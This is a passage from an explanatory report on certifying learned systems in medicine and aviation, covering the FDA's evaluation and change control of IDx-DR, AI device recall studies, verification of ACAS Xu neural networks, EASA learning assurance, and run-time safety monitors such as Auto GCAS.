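The FDA judged that IDx-DR's benefits outweighed its risks even though it missed about one in eight cases, a failure rate that would be unacceptable for an aircraft system used in emergencies. The comparison was with the care patients were actually getting. Of 100 people with undetected retinopathy, fewer than 50 would go for their eye examination on schedule, so even a specialist who missed nothing would detect fewer than half. Screening all 100 with IDx-DR in primary care would detect about 87. Specialists also miss some cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by looking into the eye, judged by the same grading scale, although those studies had different patients.

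This benefit depends on who uses the device. A patient who stops yearly visits to a good specialist because of the device's negative results may be worse off.

The FDA also reasoned that retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so the next screening gives another chance to detect a missed case. Two screenings in a row would miss only 1.6% of diseased patients if each missed 12.8% independently, but another study in the FDA's summary suggests that the errors are not independent. Operators photographed 24 people ten times each, using two cameras of the same model, and 23 of them received the same answer every time they had a usable set of images. An immediate repeat would therefore probably miss the same patient again.

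Screening a year later should help more, because the disease may be easier to see by then. The trial supports this, since the program detected every participant whose retinopathy was beyond the lower end of the "more than mild" range. It was less reliable at detecting macular swelling. When disease revealed by the scans is included, the program missed four of the 51 participants whose disease threatened their sight, and a year might have been too long for those four to wait.

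### Changing the program after approval

A trial result applies to the version that was tested. The special controls therefore required IDx to define in advance how much the program could change before the company needed a new clearance. For example, the FDA cleared version 2.3 through a new 510(k) in June 2022 (FDA, *IDx-DR v2.3*, 2022).

A manufacturer could improve a learned program every few months by training it on more images, but a new application each time would take too long. The FDA now accepts a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews along with the original application. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them,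 and an assessment of the changes' impact.

Suppose the manufacturer of a retinal screening program wants to add a second camera that takes the same kind of photograph. A plan could cover this as follows:

- **Description of changes:** The manufacturer names the new camera and states that the program will still give the same two results for the same kind of patient.
- **Modification protocol:** Staff photograph patients with both cameras, including at least 200 with the disease. The manufacturer releases the update only if the 95% interval for sensitivity stays above 80%. Detecting 174 of the 200 would pass, because the interval starts at about 81.5%, but detecting 168 would fail.
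- **Impact assessment:** More clinics could offer screening, but the new camera might blur small blood vessels. Retraining could also make the program worse on photographs from the old camera, so the manufacturer has to test that as well.

Using the same photographs to detect glaucoma would fall outside the plan because it would be a new intended use, with a different reference examination and different consequences for a missed case. The manufacturer would have to apply again.

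Some camera changes are too large to treat as routine. The maker of IDx-DR, now called Digital Diagnostics, developed a version for a cheaper handheld camera that takes only one image per eye and covers less of the retina. It funded a new prospective study at eight primary care sites in 2023, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

A plan can also go wrong if the manufacturer keeps reusing the same test patients. Suppose it trains 20 new versions, all with a true sensitivity of 87%, and tests each on the same 200 diseased patients. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best score will typically be about four points too high. The manufacturer might then mistake that version for an improvement and release it. The protocol should require fresh patients for the final test, or at least limit how often the old ones are reused.

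The FDA first finalised this guidance in December 2024. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found that the eligible changes and the required parts were almost the same as in the draft, although the title now covered AI in general instead of only machine learning. The FDA issued the current edition in August 2025 and still listed it as final in February 2026. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance applies to all three main routes to market and includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application.

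### IDx-DR in a German hospital

According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer has reported that more than 1,000 clinics use the program. The manufacturer accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians, which gives it a financial reason to prevent missed cases. However, patients can claim only if they find out that the program missed their disease.

A diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany, tested the program under less favourable conditions than those of the American trial. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports on 875 inpatients from 2020 and 2021. Only 555 (63.4%) received a result. Staff could not obtain a full set of photographs for 92, and the program rejected the photographs of another 228.

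Much of the gap from the trial's 96.1% probably arose because the German staff used no eye drops and could not retake photographs that the program had rejected. In the American trial, 64.7% of participants had usable photographs at the first attempt, almost the same share as in Germany, and retakes and eye drops produced usable photographs for most of the rest. In Karlsburg, only 32% of patients with pupils under 3 mm received a result.

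Getting usable photographs also depended on the camera and the operator. Staff photographed 47 patients with a Zeiss camera, which the American approval doesn't cover, and could not get a full set from 40% of them. A medical student's share of unusable photographs fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months. This is only one person, but it suggests that a single four-hour course may not be enough for a clinic that rarely uses the camera.

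The European version sorts patients into four grades, from no retinopathy to severe. Among patients with a result, it matched the ophthalmologist's examination in 54.2% of cases, gave a more severe grade in 41.0% and a milder one in 4.8%. These figures look worse than the trial's partly because they count any difference in grade as an error, even one that would not change the decision to refer. The examination was also a weaker reference standard than the one in the trial, so some patients whose disease the program appeared to overrate may have had more severe disease than the ophthalmologist found.

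Hunfeld and colleagues regard overrating severity as the safer error. This is true for the individual patient, but unnecessary referrals take up specialist appointments, which the program is partly meant to save for people who need them.

The Karlsburg patients included children and people with previously treated retinopathy, two groups not covered by the FDA's approval. The study is therefore weak evidence against the FDA's decision. It does support the FDA's choice to approve the program together with a particular camera, a training course and a procedure.

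### Recalls of AI devices

Two studies have used recalls to examine whether AI devices with clinical evidence do better after approval. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found that 60 of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in all. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share reported for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route.

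Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (interval 1.6 to 4.7). This estimate is adjusted for company type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020, but not for whether the product included hardware. A scanner with an AI feature can be recalled for a faulty cable, which a clinical study of its software would not have prevented.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, did account for hardware. Of their 903 devices, 43 had been recalled by August 2024. The raw figures again favoured clinical studies:

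| Type of device | Number of devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 2.6% |
| Without one | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information about a study | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

Once the model included hardware and other characteristics, the difference in recall risk between devices with and without a clinical study became much smaller. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without one, and the uncertainty around each figure was far larger than the difference. Combining software with hardware raised the recall rate more than fourfold.

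These data do not establish that a lack of clinical evidence leads to more recalls, although it still may. Recalls are also a poor measure of diagnostic accuracy, because somebody has to notice the error first. A pump that delivers ten times the intended dose may harm a patient within hours, whereas a false negative from IDx-DR can go unnoticed for years. The patient goes home, and if their sight gets worse two years later, the clinic may assume that the disease developed after the test. A manufacturer that looks for such errors could even have more recalls than one that doesn't.

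### Clearance without a prospective trial

Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which usually does not require a prospective trial. "Unfortunately, it's not required, and so people don't do it," Tinglong Dai, a researcher on the 2025 recall study, told MedTech Dive. Digital Diagnostics' product did have such a trial. Dai has collaborated with the company on several studies, without payment.

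*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* sets a higher standard, which is evidence that patients end up healthier. The IDx-DR trial would not meet it, because the trial measured agreement with expert readers and did not follow patients to see whether they kept their sight.

Responding to the recall study, a spokesperson for the US health department, which includes the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers but remained committed to safe and effective devices. The FDA had also published draft guidance in January 2025 on the data that AI devices need. Neither the statement nor the guidance addresses the argument that manufacturers will skip trials as long as the rules let them. The FDA had still not finalized its 2023 drafts about the 510(k) route, including one on when clinical data are necessary.

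A stronger defence would be that not every device needs a trial like IDx-DR's. If a program only moves urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list, and the radiologist still reads every scan promptly, a large test on stored images may be enough. This defence is much weaker for a program whose negative result ends the examination.

Lee and colleagues suggest either requiring prospective evaluation or granting clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Expiring clearances would let useful devices reach patients sooner, but the follow-up has to include people with negative results. In the clinic where 10% of patients have retinopathy, about one in 64 patients with a negative result would have the disease. To find 25 missed cases, specialists would have to examine about 1,600 people with negative results. Few clinics or manufacturers will pay for that unless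 a regulator requires it.

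## A neural network for collision avoidance

The trial of IDx-DR measured how often a learned program is wrong. For a small network with few inputs, engineers can sometimes go further and prove that it never makes a particular mistake. Much of the research on such proofs has used the same set of neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft.

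### Why anyone wanted a network

ACAS Xu belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems designed to succeed the collision avoidance equipment on today's airliners. It uses seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, known as the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
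- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous instruction

From these it calculates a score for each of five instructions. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is needed. The other four are weak left and right turns, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns, at 3 degrees per second. The instruction with the best score is selected.

A lookup table can do this without a neural network. The designers calculated the scores in advance for millions of situations and stored them in the table, so the aircraft only has to look up the nearest entry. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the difficulty was the table's size. The full version is hundreds of gigabytes. Leaving out entries where the scores change smoothly reduces it to 120 million situations with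 five scores each, or 2.4 GB at four bytes per score. To run on the computers already certified for aircraft, it would have to shrink to about 120 MB. Newer computers have plenty of memory, but certifying one is slow and expensive.

Julian and colleagues therefore trained networks to reproduce the scores. The prototype that later researchers studied has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous instructions and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network passes the other five inputs through 300 units in six layers and produces five scores. Each has 13,305 learned numbers, or about 600,000 across all 45 networks. Together they fit into 2.4 MB, a thousandth the size of the table.

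A network can reproduce the scores closely but give different advice, because the two best instructions often have nearly the same score. With ordinary training, a network gave the same turning instructions as the table only 72–74% of the time. Penalising errors that could change which instruction scored best raised this to 90–94%. In simulations of millions of encounters, Julian and colleagues found that the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, because it smoothed out jumps between neighbouring entries. But the network could still turn the aircraft towards the intruder in a few encounters, even if its average results were good.

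### Searching for a counterexample

Each unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is active and outputs the sum. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Such a unit is called a ReLU, and its output is max(0, x), where x is the sum. Once engineers know which units are active, the network reduces to linear arithmetic, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, can determine whether any input satisfies a given set of linear constraints.

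*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method to whole networks. The user states a property as limits on the inputs and outputs, for example that an intruder close ahead never produces "clear of conflict". Reluplex then searches for an input within the limits that breaks the property. If it finds one, engineers can run that counterexample through the network themselves. If it rules out every possibility, the property holds for all inputs within the limits, including those between the entries of the table.

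A network with one input and two units shows how this works:

y = max(0, x − 2) + max(0, 4 − x).

Suppose the property is that y is at least 1.5 whenever x is between 0 and 6. The search is for an x in that range with y below 1.5. Two units make four cases:

| First unit | Second unit | Range of x | Value of y | Can y be below 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 2 to 4 | 2 | No |
| Active | Inactive | 4 to 6 | x − 2, so at least 2 | No |
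| Inactive | Active | 0 to 2 | 4 − x, so at least 2 | No |
| Inactive | Inactive | None, because x can't be both below 2 and above 4 | None | No |

No case contains a counterexample, so the property holds for every x in the range. If the property had been that y never exceeds 3.5, the second case would have contained a counterexample at x = 6, where y is 4.

With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so Reluplex has to avoid checking most of them. It starts with trial values for all the units, some of which may break the network's rules, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after it has repaired the same unit five times. Each split narrows the possible values of other units and often settles whether they are active. In the small example, limiting x to between 5 and 6 makes the first unit always active and the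 second always inactive, so no split is needed. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the units often settled all the others.

These shortcuts don't always work. Katz and colleagues proved that checking a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the number of units.

### What Reluplex found

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, four of them on most of the 45 networks. In this version of the networks, the lowest score is the best. The times are totals for all the networks on which the search finished:

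| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | 45 | Held on 41, no answer on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held on 1, failed on 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held on all | 8 hours |
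| 4. Intruder close ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held on all | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Held | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Failed | 11 hours |
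| 9. Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | 1 | Held | 28 hours |
| 10. Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 5.5 hours |

This was a large advance on the tools of the time. Reluplex solved each of eight simpler problems within 93 seconds, while the best of five general-purpose solvers finished three of them within four hours.

The counterexample to property 8 was useful because it confirmed a disagreement between the network and the table that had also appeared in simulations. Katz and colleagues planned to correct the disagreement by retraining the network.

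They decided that the failures of property 2 were acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous instruction, so after a turn they may favour another turn even when the intruder is far away. This is a reasonable explanation, though it means the property was wrong, not the networks. The search exposed this mistake by producing counterexamples, but nothing would prompt anyone to re-examine a badly chosen property that held.

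### Whether the property is the right one

Property 3 held on all 42 networks, but it covers a narrow situation. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, and the two aircraft are flying almost straight at each other, both at 960 feet per second or more. If they are at the same height, they will meet in less than a second. Even a strong, immediate turn would move the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The proof usefully rules out an absurd instruction, but the turn it guarantees comes too late to help.

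The ten properties also concern only one instruction at a time, whereas an encounter can last for minutes, and each instruction changes the situation in which the network gives the next one. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whole encounters. They favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, immediate turns, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. They defined a near collision as the aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. They divided all possible near collisions into 1,267,200 groups and worked backwards from each group, second by second, to see whether the networks' instructions could have led there from a safe distance.

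The search usually found a near collision in less than a minute, and replaying the encounters with the original networks gave the same result. In one encounter, a faster intruder comes from behind, and the aircraft is already moving out of its path when the networks' output turns it back. In another, the instruction switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, and the number representing its direction jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause.

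These results don't contradict the Reluplex proofs, because none of the ten properties is that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Even a network that copied the table exactly would not guarantee that, because it would also copy any advice that leads to a collision.

Random simulation is much less likely to reveal such encounters. When Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million random encounters in which the vertical separation was shrinking, they found an average of 0.07 near collisions per batch, so about 93% of batches would contain none. In 150 million of these simulations, they found no near collision in which the aircraft's own speed was above 343 feet per second, although working backwards had revealed one at 964 feet per second.

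### Rounding errors

A proof can also be wrong because of the arithmetic behind it. Computers normally round decimal numbers to a limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because the format has no room for the extra digit. Adding 1 twice therefore leaves the number unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding their sum gives 16,777,218, so the order of the additions can change the result.

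Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would make it at least ten times slower. A search can take millions of steps, so rounding errors could build up until the program rules out a case that contains a counterexample. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated from the original equations if it exceeded one in a million. They acknowledge that this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee them. DO-333, the supplement on mathematical proof in airliner software, accepts only methods that never report a false property as true, so an applicant could not rely on this version of Reluplex alone.

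The computer on the aircraft also rounds numbers, and may add them in a different order. If "clear of conflict" and "strong left" have almost equal scores, rounding could reverse them. One remedy is to prove a stricter property, such as that the right instruction wins by more than the largest possible rounding error. This wouldn't work where the scores really are that close, and engineers would have to decide whether either instruction is safe there.

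### How far proofs reach

Reluplex needed 50 hours to check one property of one 300-unit network. Researchers have since built faster tools. But in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) cite a comparison of verification methods for air-to-air collision avoidance in which no tool was both scalable and complete (guaranteed to reach an answer eventually). In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) judged formal tools too slow for real aerospace networks, such as those that find a runway in camera images.

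Rounding the inputs before they reach the network avoids part of the problem. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, so engineers can test it exhaustively by running it on every one, as they could with a function of one 8-bit number. This works for a network of any type or size, as long as there are few enough possible inputs.

Bak and Tran used this method to prove that, under their assumptions, a rounded version of the system avoids every near collision if its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. However, 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, faster than an airliner cruises, so the proof would not help most unmanned aircraft. At speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found a near collision.

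Christensen and colleagues test a network on every entry of the original table and store the entries it gets wrong in a smaller table. In use, the combined system, which they call a Safety Net, checks the smaller table first and consults the network only if the situation isn't there. The best networks were right for at least 97% of the entries. The whole system took up almost a thousand times less space than the original table for horizontal turns, and more than ten times less for climbs and descents. The tests used simplified open-source collision avoidance systems, and the tables for the full versions are up to 10,000 times larger.

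The guarantee covers only the points in the table. A real intruder will usually be between two points, so the system would have to round its measurements to the nearest point for the guarantee to apply. An earlier Safety Net by other researchers also covered the space between the points. They applied formal verification to 304,000 small regions, but only for one pair of speeds and with both aircraft at the same height.

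Both versions depend on a table that gives the right answer for every situation. A runway detector has no such table, and there are far too many possible images to check them all, even if the images are small and greyscale.

### Full coverage from a few tests

Following DO-178C is no substitute for these proofs. The very short program that runs an ACAS Xu network multiplies, adds, and checks whether each sum is above zero. That check has a single condition, and almost any input exercises it both ways, because some units will be active and others inactive. A few more tests cover the code that picks the best score. A handful of encounters can therefore be enough to reach the coverage required at level A. Replacing all 600,000 learned numbers with random ones would make the advice worthless, but the same tests would probably still reach full coverage.

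Tracing requirements to code doesn't help with a neural network, because every requirement leads to the same few lines of arithmetic rather than to the learned parameters that determine which way the aircraft turns. Durand and colleagues conclude that developers must also trace requirements to the training data.

### EASA's learning assurance

Learning assurance reflects this shift from code to data. De Cacqueray and colleagues tried the process on in-flight refuelling, and the European regulator EASA develops it in the second issue of its concept paper on AI, published in March 2024. Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and testing on the way up. Learning assurance puts two Vs side by side to make a W. One V covers the trained network, and the other covers the version in the aircraft's computer.

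The work starts with describing the operating domain. For ACAS Xu, this includes distances of up to 60,760 feet, aircraft speeds of 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and an intruder at any angle. For a runway detector, it would include the types of runway, the weather, the time of day and how often each combination occurs. The data requirements follow from this description, as they did for the refuelling images.

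Next, they divide the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the network, and a test set. Durand and colleagues recommend that a separate team keep the test set and never show it to the developers. Every change to the data or labels should be recorded so that a reviewer can confirm that no test image was used in training. The test set should also contain rare cases, weighted by how likely they are in service.

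The developers use the test set to estimate generalisation, which is how well the network performs on new inputs. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA wants a numerical bound on generalisation and evidence that the network behaves stably throughout the operating domain, including at its edges. ACAS Xu is an unusually easy case because developers can compare the network with the table at all 120 million points, whereas for a network that takes camera images they have only a sample of the possible inputs.

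The second V is necessary because the network on the aircraft may differ from the one the developers trained. They might store its learned weights with fewer digits to save memory, or run it on a processor that adds numbers in a different order. They therefore have to repeat tests on the aircraft's own computer and re-prove any property they proved before changing the weights.

### How many test images

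Suppose a runway detector's true error rate is p, and it makes errors on a share p̂ of n test images. If the images are independent and come from the same mixture of situations as in service, a result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that p̂ is misleading by more than ε:

P(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to be 0.05, which gives

n = ln(2/0.05) / (2ε²) = ln 40 / (2ε²).

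To estimate the error rate to within 0.001, the developers need 3.689 / 0.000002, or about 1.8 million images. Each additional decimal place of precision requires a hundred times as many, so estimating it to within 0.0001 would require about 184 million.

The inequality is conservative because it holds for any error rate. If the detector is wrong about 1% of the time, the margin-of-error formula used for IDx-DR's subgroups gives about 38,000 images for the same precision. If the detector makes no errors in the test, 3,000 images are enough to put the rate below 0.001 by the rule of three. Developers who expect few errors should therefore use a method designed for small rates.

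All these figures hold only if the images are independent, and consecutive video frames are not. A camera taking ten frames a second produces 1.8 million images in about 51 hours. If only one frame a minute counts as a new situation, the same number takes more than 30,000 hours of flight, and if only one per landing counts, it takes 1.8 million landings.

The calculation also assumes that the developers chose the network before anyone looked at the test results. If they test 20 networks on the same images and keep the best, the 2 in the inequality becomes 40, and the number of images needed rises to 3.3 million. Training selects from far more candidates. One ACAS Xu network has 13,305 32-bit numbers, so there are 2^425,760 possible networks. By the same inequality, performance on the training data would reliably indicate performance on new data only with about 150 billion independent samples.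 This version of the bound is very loose, but it explains why EASA wants separate test data.

An acceptable error rate for single images depends on how the aircraft uses them. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025), of NASA's Ames Research Center, analyses a system that warns pilots if they taxi towards a "no entry" sign. Missing a sign is a minor failure, because the pilots should see it themselves. A fault tree, adjusted for flight length and the number of signs, gives the network a failure limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, in effect one missed sign in 5,000. The network receives 12 images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign once the network has detected it in enough of them.

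Suppose the system requires six detections out of 12. If errors in different images are independent, the network can miss the sign in about 12% of images and still meet the limit. Measuring that rate to within one percentage point takes about 18,000 independent images, which is practical. But if mud on the sign makes the network fail on all 12 images together, the average miss rate can be no higher than 0.02%. The true requirement lies between those figures, and to determine it the developers have to find out how strongly the errors are correlated.

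DO-178C assigns ordinary software an assurance level but no failure rate. Pai expects regulators to require both for learned components. A network with fixed weights is deterministic, so its failure rate is how often it encounters images that it gets wrong. That rate can change when the aircraft moves to another airport, even though the network is the same.

For rarer failures, Durand and colleagues favour a statistical method that concentrates simulated tests on the situations where the network is most likely to fail, then corrects for how common those situations are. This method needs far fewer tests than random sampling and does not require analysing the network's internals. However, its estimate depends on the simulator and on the assumed frequency of each situation.

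### Rules still in preparation

EASA is still turning learning assurance into formal rules. In November 2025, it proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had still not replied to them. The proposal sets out general standards, and a second proposal, which Unmanned Airspace reported was due in 2026, will apply them to individual areas of aviation.

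How much of this would apply to ACAS Xu depends on who is in charge of the aircraft. EASA places AI that assists people in level 1, AI that acts under human oversight in level 2, and AI that operates with little or no human intervention in level 3. The November proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, so a network that turned an aircraft without supervision would probably fall outside it. In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a third issue of its concept paper, which explores level 3.

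Manufacturers don't have to wait for the final rules, because EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. These are requirements set for a particular project to cover what the ordinary rules don't. This lets the regulator gain experience, but applicants can't be sure the final rules will require the same evidence.

The detailed industry standard is also unfinished. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing it together as ARP6983/ED-324. Christensen and colleagues, who call it AS6983, still described it as forthcoming in August 2026. In the United States, the FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. The roadmap distinguishes systems that finish learning before delivery from those that keep learning in service, and proposes starting with lower-risk uses. It is a plan for developing requirements and does not specify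 what evidence from a manufacturer would be enough.

Developers have shown that a few learned systems, such as one that reads runway signs, can fit the existing process up to level C, according to Christensen and colleagues, who consider the standard methods insufficient for higher levels. A wrong instruction from ACAS Xu could cause a collision, so a network solely responsible for avoiding one would need level A. Unless new methods can support that level, the designers will have to give the network less responsibility, for example by adding a separate run-time monitor.

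## Bounding a learned component with a trusted monitor

Engineers who cannot show that a network is safe can still limit the harm it does. The network controls the aircraft in normal conditions, while a simpler program checks for danger and switches control to a basic, well-verified fallback when necessary. Engineers call this run-time assurance because much of the protection comes from checks during use rather than before approval.

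*ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the idea to 1998, when Seto and colleagues named it the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha's "Using simplicity to control complexity" applied it to aircraft in 2001. ASTM, a standards organisation, turned it into standard F3269 in 2017. NASA says its research on small drones, which included ground-collision avoidance, prompted the standard. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021).

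### Which parts need certification

ASTM calls the untrusted part the complex function. It can be a neural network, a commercial autopilot whose source code nobody can obtain, or even a human pilot. Four trusted parts surround it:

| Part | What it does | Must it meet the required assurance level? |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Controls the aircraft in normal conditions | No |
| Input manager | Checks sensor data before the other trusted parts use them | Yes |
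| Safety monitor | Compares the aircraft's behaviour, the complex function's output or both with set limits | Yes |
| Switch | Passes on commands from one source at a time, as the monitor directs | Yes |
| Recovery function | Produces commands that keep the aircraft safe | Yes |

The input manager rejects values such as "not a number", which could pass a limit check on the elevators undetected. It also compares measurements. If GPS shows the aircraft moving at 20 metres per second while the measured wheel speed is zero, at least one of the measurements is wrong.

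According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the trusted parts need the same assurance level that the complex function would have needed on its own. If bad steering could be catastrophic, all four parts need level A. The method saves work only because these parts can be simple. For example, a function that only applies the brakes is much easier to verify than a network that steers by camera.

The designer sets two limits. If the aircraft crosses the outer one, the protection has failed. The recovery function takes over at the inner one, called the trigger threshold. The gap between them has to allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

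Suppose an aircraft taxis at 25 knots (12.9 metres per second) and its wheels leave the pavement if it gets 10 metres from the centreline. The network has steered it 5 degrees off course, and the recovery function can only brake in a straight line, at 2 metres per second squared. The aircraft rolls 41 metres before stopping and moves 3.6 metres sideways. A one-second delay before braking adds 1.1 metres, so the monitor must act by the time the aircraft is 5.3 metres from the centreline. At half the speed, the aircraft moves only 1.5 metres sideways, including the delay, so the monitor can act as late as 8.5 metres from the centreline.

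The designer also has to work out the coverage, meaning the conditions in which the protection works:

coverage = (conditions where some monitor works) ∩ (conditions where some recovery function works).

If the monitor needs GPS and the brakes need an ice-free surface, the network may steer only where there is a GPS signal and no ice.

ASTM expects developers to be able to improve the complex function after approval with few changes to the certification. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) described the goal as getting the FAA to agree that the monitors and architecture are sufficient for this. The trusted parts could stay the same, but developers would still have to check that those parts can handle the new network's behaviour. If a new version sometimes swerved by 15 degrees, the aircraft in the example would move 10.7 metres sideways while braking,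 even with no delay, so no threshold would be early enough.

### A monitor for fighter pilots

The best-known example in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of an F-16 fighter when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It contains no learned component. The pilot, who may be unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on a target, takes the place of the complex function.

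According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the system uses GPS and a digital terrain database to compare the aircraft's current and projected position with the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes the escape as a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up. Because the manoeuvre is standard, the system can predict the escape path and wait to act until almost the last moment when that path would still clear the ground.

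That moment depends heavily on the dive. At 250 metres per second and 60 degrees below the horizon, the aircraft loses 217 metres of height every second. If it takes two seconds to roll level and build up the pull, that uses about 430 metres. Gravity offsets roughly 1 g, leaving about 4 g to bend the flight path into a curve with a radius of

v² / 4g = 250² / 39.2 ≈ 1,600 metres.

Levelling out along this curve uses another 1,600 × (1 − cos 60°) = 800 metres, so the recovery has to start about 1,230 metres, or 4,000 feet, above flat ground. In a 30-degree dive at the same speed, 460 metres is enough. An alarm set to one fixed height would therefore either come too late in steep dives or go off needlessly in shallow ones.

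Popular Science reported two cases in which pilots passed out from high acceleration. Auto GCAS engaged at about 2,600 feet in one and 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery. The system returns control to the pilot once the flight path is clear of nearby terrain.

Hobbs and Li list the design priorities in order as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". The system's purpose comes last because an unnecessary pull-up could injure the pilot, ruin an attack or cause a collision with another aircraft in formation. Pilots might also turn the system off. In one study that Hobbs and Li cite, a pilot thought a single mistake would probably be enough to make them do so. The designers therefore made the system wait until after a pilot would have reacted.

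The US Air Force planned to fit about 640 F-16s, according to DefenceTalk. If each flew 200 hours a year and the system pulled up unnecessarily once in 1,000 hours, the fleet would have 128 false recoveries a year. Real saves have averaged little more than one a year. A low false alarm rate is therefore essential. Waiting until the last moment to pull up reduces false alarms, but it leaves less room for errors in the position or terrain data.

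Auto GCAS entered service on the F-16 in 2014. Hobbs and Li report that it has saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same figures. DefenceTalk reported a forecast, made before the system entered service, that it would save 14 aircraft and ten people over the remaining life of the F-16.

These saves are good evidence that a monitor can work outside a laboratory, but a list of saves leaves out the emergencies in which the system failed. Even if it had never failed, 12 successes in a row would be compatible with a system that misses about one emergency in five. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of the fatal F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The service record is too short to establish that figure, which needs other evidence, such as flight tests and analysis of earlier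 crashes.

The F-35 has had Auto GCAS since 2019, and the US Navy is preparing to install it on two more types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Taiwan has ordered it but had not yet installed it when one of its F-16s crashed into the sea in January 2026. A former F-16 instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) warned against blaming the crash on the lack of Auto GCAS. The system takes data from the aircraft's mission computer, he said, so it cannot work if that computer fails.

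### How much a monitor helps

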